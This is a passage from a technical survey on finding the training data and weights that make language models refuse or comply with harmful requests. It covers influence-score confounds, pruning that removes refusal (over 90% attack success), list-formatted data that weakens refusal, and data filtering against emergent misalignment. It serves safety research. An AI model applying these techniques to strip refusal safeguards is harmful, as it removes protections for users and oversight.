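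The additive model suggests why one anchor can fail. Suppose a gradient has two numbers, one for features that the harmful and safe anchors share, such as their topic, and one for complying. The harmful anchor is $(1, 0.3)$ and the safe anchor is $(1, -0.3)$. A training example with gradient $(-0.5, 0.4)$ pushes the model towards complying, but its inner product with the harmful anchor is −0.38, so it ranks low. Subtracting the safe anchor from the harmful one removes the shared feature and raises the score to +0.24.

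Subtracting the baseline did not cancel the effect of layout. With anchors about illegal activities, 45 of the 100 top-ranked Alpaca examples asked for a list. With anchors about hate speech, 32 of the 100 were maths or unit-conversion problems. Harmful answers often consist of numbered steps, while refusals are usually prose, so the difference between the anchors probably includes a difference in layout.

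Ranking lists highly was correct if the score was meant to predict how much fine-tuning on an example would weaken refusal. When the researchers rewrote 100 random responses as lists, for example by putting "1." at the start, the attack success rate after fine-tuning rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. But a high score did not mean that an example's content had anything to do with harm.

The score also measured more than whether an example was a list, maths or prose. In a test on GSM8K, which contains only maths word problems, the 100 highest-ranked examples led to an attack success rate of 53.4%, compared with 41.0% for random examples and 19.4% for the lowest-ranked. The subject could not explain this order, but differences in how the solutions were written might.

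### Removing parameters that matter for everything

Many of the parameters that a model needs to refuse are ones it needs to write any sentence at all. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried to separate the two kinds in Llama 2 chat models. They scored each weight $w$ by roughly how much the loss on a text would change if the weight became zero, averaged over a set of texts:

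$$I(w) = \mathbb{E}\left|\,w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\right|.$$

The set-difference method computes the scores once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions and answers. It then takes the weights with the highest refusal scores and drops any that also have high scores on the ordinary texts.

Removing less than 3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights in this way raised attack success from near zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. When Wei and colleagues skipped the subtraction and removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, the model also stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 35%. That is no better than guessing, since three of the tests have two options per question and the other three mostly have four. A model this damaged may fail to refuse only because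 it can no longer write coherent sentences.

A variant of the method works with directions in each weight matrix instead of single weights. Wei and colleagues removed the six directions most important for refusals, excluding any part that overlapped with the 96 most important for ordinary answers. Attack success rose to 71% and accuracy stayed at 58%.

The subtraction does not remove the effects of features that the refusal examples have and the ordinary ones lack, including the harmful topics of the requests and the wording of the refusals. Weights that respond to "fraud" or produce "I cannot" can therefore stay on the list. The test of success could not reveal the problem with wording, because it counted a reply as harmful if it lacked certain refusal phrases. A model that had lost its stock phrases but declined in other words would have counted as complying. The method can also discard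 weights that are essential for refusing if they are also essential for ordinary writing.

Later work also separates the two roles. *NeuronTune* (2025) selected 2,000 safety neurons and 2,000 neurons for general ability in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between 64 and 104 neurons were in both groups, depending on the threshold. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) applies the set difference to another score, the size of a weight multiplied by the size of its inputs. *Tripwire* (2026) criticises methods that skip this step and choose neurons with a classifier for harmful and harmless prompts, because the chosen neurons may only correlate with safety or may matter for everything. Wei and colleagues had found evidence of this problem. More than half of the attention heads in their model distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, but for the same loss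 of general ability, removing the most accurate heads weakened refusal less than the set difference did.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, used gradient descent, rather than ranking and subtraction, to learn which parts of a model to switch off, with a penalty that kept the selection small. Removing the selected 3.03% of attention heads and 0.79% of neurons raised attack success from 0.8% to 96.9% and preserved 92.1% of general ability.

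If these methods locate refusal itself, they should find much the same parameters whichever harmful requests a researcher uses. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su et al., 2026) tested this with ten datasets of harmful requests. It measured overlap as the number of parameters shared by all ten selections, divided by the number that appeared in at least one. For one setting of the set-difference method in Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing the parameters for general ability reduced the overlap from 0.29 to 0.18. For a method that selects whole neurons, the overlap in the same model fell from 0.62 to 0.16. Much of the agreement between datasets therefore came from parameters that matter for general ability.

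This measure is strict because it excludes a parameter if even one dataset does not select it. If the ten selections are the same size and the parameters not common to all ten each appear in only one selection, an overlap of 0.18 means that 69% of each selection is common to all ten. The low figures therefore do not rule out a stable core.

Subtracting the baseline removed the parameters for general ability but left a clear effect of topic in the selected weights. When each dataset covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, datasets that were more similar in meaning had more overlap in their selected weights, with correlations between similarity and overlap of 0.51 to 0.77. For the neuron method, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

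### Adjusting by regression

Without a suitable baseline, a researcher can estimate the confounds' effects from the scores themselves. A linear regression over many completions has the form

$$\text{score}_i = a + b_1\,\text{refusal}_i + b_2\,\text{length}_i + b_3\,\text{format}_i + b_4\,\text{topic}_i + e_i,$$

where $\text{refusal}_i$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $e_i$ is what the other terms do not explain. The coefficient $b_1$ estimates how much refusals differ in score from other texts of the same length, format and topic. To correct influence scores, a researcher can leave out the refusal term and rank training examples by $e_i$.

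Studies of which chatbot answers people or AI judges prefer often use this approach. *MedArena* (2026), which collects clinicians' preferences, adjusts for length, headers, lists, bold text and citations. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) estimates how features of an answer affect a judge's choice while controlling for the difference in word count. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) adjusted a ranking of 116 models for the style of their French answers, which moved 36 of them by at least ten places. But long answers tended to have more lists and bold text, which made the separate effects of these features hard to estimate.

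Refusal and length are likely to be even harder to separate. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard error of the refusal coefficient is 2.3 times as large as it would be with no correlation. If refusals and answers never have similar lengths, they can't be matched on length. The regression will still give an estimate, but it will depend entirely on the assumed relation between length and score.

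That relation is often nonlinear. If a text's first token has a log-probability of −6 and its other tokens have −0.1 each, its mean log-probability is −0.69 with 10 tokens, −0.22 with 50 and −0.13 with 200. On average, each extra token raises the mean about 20 times as much between 10 and 50 tokens as between 50 and 200. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows for diminishing returns with a curve that flattens as the length difference grows. For a mean log-probability, a term in $1/T$ would fit better, because averaging divides the first token's contribution by the token count $T$.

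Like matching, regression can remove part of what the researcher is looking for. For example, adjusting influence scores for layout would have hidden the lists in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, even though those lists did weaken refusal.

A trusted second measure can help separate bias from a real effect. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated ratings of how appropriately language learners word their requests. Longer requests deserve somewhat higher ratings, because polite supporting phrases add words. The study therefore subtracts the human rating from the AI rating, and finds that the difference still rises by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, scores also rose with length, but the association practically disappeared once the regression included reference scores.

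For refusal, the second measure could be the share of refusals among sampled replies. If the contrast still rises with the difference in length between the safe and unsafe completions among prompts with the same refusal rate, length is distorting it. This test needs accurate labels, since a judge that mistakes long warnings for refusals would bias the measured refusal rate by length too.

A regression does not correct for a property it leaves out. For instance, if another model wrote all the unsafe answers and none of the refusals, the refusal coefficient would include the effect of authorship. Adding a term for authorship would not help, because authorship and refusal would coincide exactly in such data.

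The table shows what each correction removes if its assumptions hold, and what it leaves in.

| Correction | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the base model's score | Wording and topic effects that both models share | Refusal formulas and other habits from chat training; every confound in a gradient |
| Subtract the score after a neutral prompt | Wording, including learned formulas; any tendency to refuse everything | Topic |
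| Subtract both | Wording, learned formulas and shared topic effects; any tendency to refuse everything | Topic effects that training changed; more noise |
| Subtract the score without a system prompt | The response's wording and the topic of the user's prompt | Everything else that the system prompt encourages, such as a cautious tone |
| Subtract similarity to safe examples | Features that the harmful and safe examples share | Layout and other consistent differences between them |
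| Drop parameters that matter for general ability | Parameters for ordinary writing, including some that refusal needs | Parameters for harmful topics and for the wording of refusals |
| Regression | Measured properties, and any part of refusal that goes with them | Unmeasured properties; effects with a different shape from the one assumed |

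## Testing a located signal by removing data and retraining

Until someone retrains the model on different data, even a well-corrected influence score is only a hypothesis about what a training example did. Researchers can test it by editing the data, retraining the model and counting how often it refuses. If the score identifies parameters instead of training examples, they can test it by switching those parameters off.

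### Removing, swapping and adding back

Removing examples and retraining shows whether a model can learn the behaviour without them. If refusals become rarer, the examples mattered. If the refusal rate stays the same, the removed examples may still have taught the original model to refuse, because the remaining ones may be enough to teach the same behaviour. For example, if 500 refusals are enough to teach a model to refuse and the dataset contains 5,000, removing the 2,000 with the highest scores leaves 3,000, and the retrained model still refuses.

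With preference pairs, researchers can also swap the chosen and rejected labels. DPO follows the gradient of the contrast between the two completions, so swapping the labels reverses a pair's initial effect on the parameters. If a set of pairs changes some behaviour by $p$, removing the set changes it by $-p$, and swapping the labels changes it by about $-2p$.

Swapping the chosen and rejected completions keeps the prompts, the texts and the number of pairs the same, but it gives weaker evidence about causes than removing the pairs. If the chosen completion complied and the rejected one refused, the swapped pair trains the model to refuse, which could make refusals more common even if the model had learned to comply from other data.

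Adding examples to a dataset that lacks the behaviour tests whether those examples, combined with the existing data, are enough to produce it.

All three tests act on whole examples, so they cannot show which property of an example was responsible. *What is in Your Safe Data?* reports that rewriting harmless answers as lists weakened refusal. Removing such lists might restore refusals, which would show that the examples mattered, but it would be wrong to conclude that their content was harmful.

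### A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

In the Goodfire study of OLMo 2, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted, whereas many studies plant bad examples in a dataset and try to find them. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only if the user added an instruction about the form of the reply. For example, the model always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, before and after DPO. With "(no more than 50 words)" added to the end of the request, it still always refused before DPO but complied in 95% of its replies afterwards.

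Xiao and Aranguri compared three ways of ranking the roughly 378,000 preference pairs in the DPO dataset by how much each pair contributed to the behaviour.

Their own method is an activation probe, a direction in the model's internal values. They found 150 prompts that led to harmful replies only after DPO and only with the added instruction. For each prompt, they ran the pre-DPO and post-DPO replies through the pre-DPO model, then subtracted its average activations on the pre-DPO reply from those on the post-DPO reply. The probe is the average of these 150 differences. They then computed the same difference for every preference pair, chosen minus rejected, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the probe.

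The gradient method was LESS, adapted to DPO. Its targets were the same 150 prompts, each with a harmful reply as the chosen completion and a harmless reply as the rejected one. The target gradient is therefore the gradient of a log-probability contrast between unsafe and safe completions. The third method used GPT-5-mini as a judge to rate the toxicity of both completions in each pair, then ranked the pairs by the difference between the two ratings.

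Xiao and Aranguri removed the top-ranked pairs, retrained the model from its pre-DPO version and tested it on 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with an instruction about form. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the probe, about 8% of the data, cut harmful replies by 63%, more than the judge or the gradient method achieved. But when they removed the smallest number of pairs, both of those methods did better than the probe. They may therefore suit someone who wants to read only the few examples most responsible for the harmful replies, although ranking the whole dataset cost about $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge, compared with $30 with the finished probe.

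Swapping the labels of the probe's top-ranked pairs cut harmful replies by 78%, compared with 63% for removal. This can't confirm that swapping has twice the effect of removal, because harmful replies can't fall by more than 100%.

The probe seems to measure more than topic. Sexual stories and insults appear at both ends of its ranking. In the top five pairs, the chosen completion complies and the rejected one declines, and in the bottom five the reverse is true. A score that measured only topic would have ranked all of these pairs close together.

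Length and wording are harder to rule out, because in most pairs the completion that declines is probably also shorter and more formulaic. Activation differences do pick up such properties. When Xiao and Aranguri used them to group training pairs without a target behaviour in mind, one cluster reflected formatting changes and another wordier greetings. Filtering and swapping also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless questions, so the edits probably affected refusal more generally.

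Twenty language models had written the completions. Xiao and Aranguri got the largest reduction, 84%, by dropping every pair that included a completion from any of the four worst models. If the models contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the pairs. Having less data does not seem to explain the whole reduction, because different ranking methods picked different sets of four models, and dropping some sets worked better than dropping others. But dropping a model removes its usual length, layout and wording along with its tendency to comply.

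### Planted data and ordinary data

In 2026, Rosser and Lee tested similar methods on planted and ordinary data. For the planted test, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. For each method, they removed the 6,000 documents it ranked highest, retrained the model and counted its misaligned answers to eight questions, each asked 100 times.

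| Method of removal | Financial documents removed | Ordinary documents removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC (gradients) | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0 | 0% |

EK-FAC, an influence function that approximates the curvature matrix to reduce computation, did only 1.8 percentage points better than random removal. With about 800 answers per model, the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, so it could easily be chance. EK-FAC also removed more of the financial documents than the activation method did, yet left about twice as much misalignment. Evidently, a method can find more of the planted documents and still miss the ones that do the most damage.

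The planted documents were all about finance, so a filter that removed all financial advice, good or bad, would have found them too, which makes the judge's perfect result less impressive.

Rosser and Lee then took about 25,000 examples from the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3 and studied seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most behaviours, removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples reduced the behaviour no more than removing as many at random. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", but removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Most of the behaviours also appeared in a model fine-tuned only on coding problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them and that almost any training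 as an assistant brings them out.

Refusal was the exception. Filtering made it less common, and the probe and the judge worked best. Training on coding problems alone did not increase it. Rosser and Lee then added the top-ranked 25% of the examples to the coding data. The model trained on this mix refused more often than one trained on the full dataset without its top-ranked 10%.

The add-back result is good evidence that these examples help teach refusal. But a model trained only on code might also start refusing after training on any ordinary conversations. Adding an equally large set of other conversations would test this. The results are mixed for log-probability contrasts. Refusal seems to come from examples that researchers can locate, but a probe and a judge located them better than gradients did.

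The study has other limitations. Rosser and Lee trained a small set of added weights on 1% of the original data, and the resulting model gave usable answers as an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. Their starting model had already been trained on conversations like those in the fine-tuning data. When they started from an earlier version, filtering worked somewhat better on the two behaviours they tested. In one case, filtering seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had also lost the other assistant behaviours, which suggests that the training run had failed. Measuring unrelated behaviours takes little extra work and can catch such failures.

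Other work also suggests that unwanted behaviours are harder to remove when nobody planted them. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a test in which planted data made a model mention goblins in about half its responses, and changing the data or training removed the effect. The same approach only partly removed made-up web links and flattery in response to nonsensical physics questions, two behaviours that came from an ordinary preference dataset.

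### Concept directions in place of sample texts

*Concept Influence* replaces the probability of a sample text, the usual target of an influence score, with an internal measure of a concept, such as being "evil". Let $a(x)$ be the model's activations at one layer for a text $x$, and $v$ the direction that represents the concept. The influence of a training example $z$ is then

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = \nabla f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla S(z), \qquad f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x).$$

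A positive score means that giving $z$ slightly more weight in training would strengthen the concept in $x$.

The target no longer depends on the probability of each word in a sample reply, which removes one source of bias, but other confounds are still possible. The score still depends on a sample text $x$, whose topic affects the gradient of $f_v$. The training example's gradient, $\nabla S(z)$, is unchanged, so the length and wording of $z$ matter as much as before. Researchers also usually find $v$ by comparing texts that express a concept with texts that don't, so $v$ may partly measure length, as the compliance direction in *DataShield* may have.

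The study tested the method on four datasets, each drawn from a single field, such as medical advice or maths problems. Half the examples in each were sound and half were misaligned. This is a better test than mixing financial advice with general conversation, because the planted examples can't be identified by their field. For the "evil" trait, removing the examples that *Concept Influence* ranked highest worked better on all four datasets than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions.

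The study also derives a simpler score, $v \cdot a(z)$, by dropping the gradients. It was about 20 times faster and did best on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by people. Training on the 5% of examples with the safest scores gave an "evil" score of 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for the full dataset, and the model followed instructions equally well. But the simple score sometimes failed to identify harmful examples among maths problems, which look nothing like ordinary "evil" text. None of these experiments measured refusal.

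Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, avoid most of the effect of length by using only two token positions in each example. Their method, representation gradient tracing, joins the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt to a gradient at the first token of the response. That gradient shows how the internal state would have to change to make the response more likely. The influence score is the cosine similarity between the joined vectors of a training example and a harmful test example.

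They planted 250 harmful examples among 4,750 ordinary ones and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the mixture. On average, 99.6% of their method's 100 top-ranked training examples were harmful, compared with 42.5% for LESS and 11.3% for TracIn. They say most gradient methods are weak because gradient size is sensitive to response length, and they too found that shorter responses had larger gradients.

Their method may have other confounds, though. The planted prompts asked for harmful things and the ordinary ones did not, so the state at the end of the prompt could have been enough to tell them apart. The planted responses that Li and colleagues print open with phrases such as "Sure, here's", which would affect the gradient at the first token. The model computes the state at the end of the prompt before the response begins, so that state can't show whether the model refused. A refusal and a compliant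 answer to the same request would differ only in the gradient. A test for refusal would need to include harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with answers that begin "Sure".

Li and colleagues measured how well they found the planted examples, but not the effect of removing them. The two measurements can give different results, as they did in Rosser and Lee's table. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difference on an equal mixture of good and bad advice. The safety classifier WildGuard identified the bad examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those WildGuard ranked highest.

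### Comparing the removed set with a matched set

The studies of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 used random removal as their main control. This control shows how much of a change comes from having less data, but it is too weak to establish what a score has located. Top-ranked examples, unlike a random set of the same size, often share a topic, a typical length and a layout, so the effect of removing them may come from those shared features.

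Suppose a model complies with 40% of harmful requests. Removing the 5,000 training pairs with the highest scores lowers this to 15%, and removing 5,000 random pairs lowers it to 39%. The score appears to explain a drop of 24 points. But suppose the highest-scoring pairs are mostly requests for violent stories with long answers, and removing 5,000 low-scoring pairs of the same kind lowers compliance to 20%. The score then accounts for only 5 of the 24 points, and selecting pairs by topic and length accounts for the other 19.

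Rosser and Lee's planted data would allow a simple version of this control. EK-FAC removed 4,249 financial documents and 1,751 ordinary ones, so the matched set would be a random selection with the same number of each. If removing that set also left about 12% of answers misaligned, EK-FAC would have distinguished financial documents from ordinary ones, but not more harmful financial documents from less harmful ones.

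None of these studies compares the removed examples with a set matched on length, format and topic together. Paulo and colleagues come closest. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, so all the examples were harmful and shared a broad topic. Their target gradient came from the misaligned model's own answers, each weighted by how much more or less aligned it was than the average answer to the same question. This weighting tends to cancel features that all the answers share. They trained 12 models for each set of removed examples, varying the starting weights and the order of the data.

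About 45% of answers were misaligned after training on all the examples. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Repeating some of the remaining examples, to keep the number of training steps the same, made little difference.

Paulo and colleagues also removed examples by length or by training loss, and found that neither predicted misalignment well. Length alone therefore does not explain their result, but this test does not replace a comparison of sets of equal length, and the high- and low-scoring examples may well differ in more than influence. The ten most influential responses that they print average 41 words, and the ten least influential average 54. Six of the ten most influential use "only", "solely" or "exclusively",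 and none of the least influential do. Twenty examples are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that the scores may favour blunt wording. Paulo and colleagues did find a moderate correlation between influence and overconfidence.

Blunt wording may not be a confound here, since overconfident bad advice may be more damaging. A matched control that removes equally blunt examples with low scores would help to find out. If misalignment changed just as much, bluntness would be enough to explain the result.

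Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, build a partial control into the score. They group preference pairs by the concepts that appear in either completion. For each group, they measure how much more often a concept appears in the chosen completions than in the rejected ones, and subtract the same figure for the rest of the dataset. They subtract it because chosen completions may be longer throughout the dataset, which would make many concepts look preferred. Their predictions of how a model's replies would change after DPO matched the actual changes with an $R^2$ of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit.

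The subtraction does not remove length differences specific to one group. If the chosen completion is 20 words longer than the rejected one in most of the data but 200 words longer in pairs where it complies and the rejected one refuses, a 180-word difference remains.

A practical way to match the removed sets is to sort the training examples into groups with similar topics, lengths and layouts. One model trains without the highest-scoring tenth of each group, and another trains without a random tenth of each group. The two removed sets then have the same mix of these features, so any consistent difference between the models must come from something else that the score measures. Both models should train for the same number of steps. Each run also needs several repetitions, because the random order of the data can change how often a model refuses.

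This design doesn't work if every example in a group is a high-scoring refusal, because the two removed sets will then be nearly the same. A text search, like the BM25 check on minimal pairs, would still be a useful comparison. Researchers could search for examples containing stock refusals, delete the same number as the score-based method removes, retrain, and check whether removing examples by score reduces refusals more.
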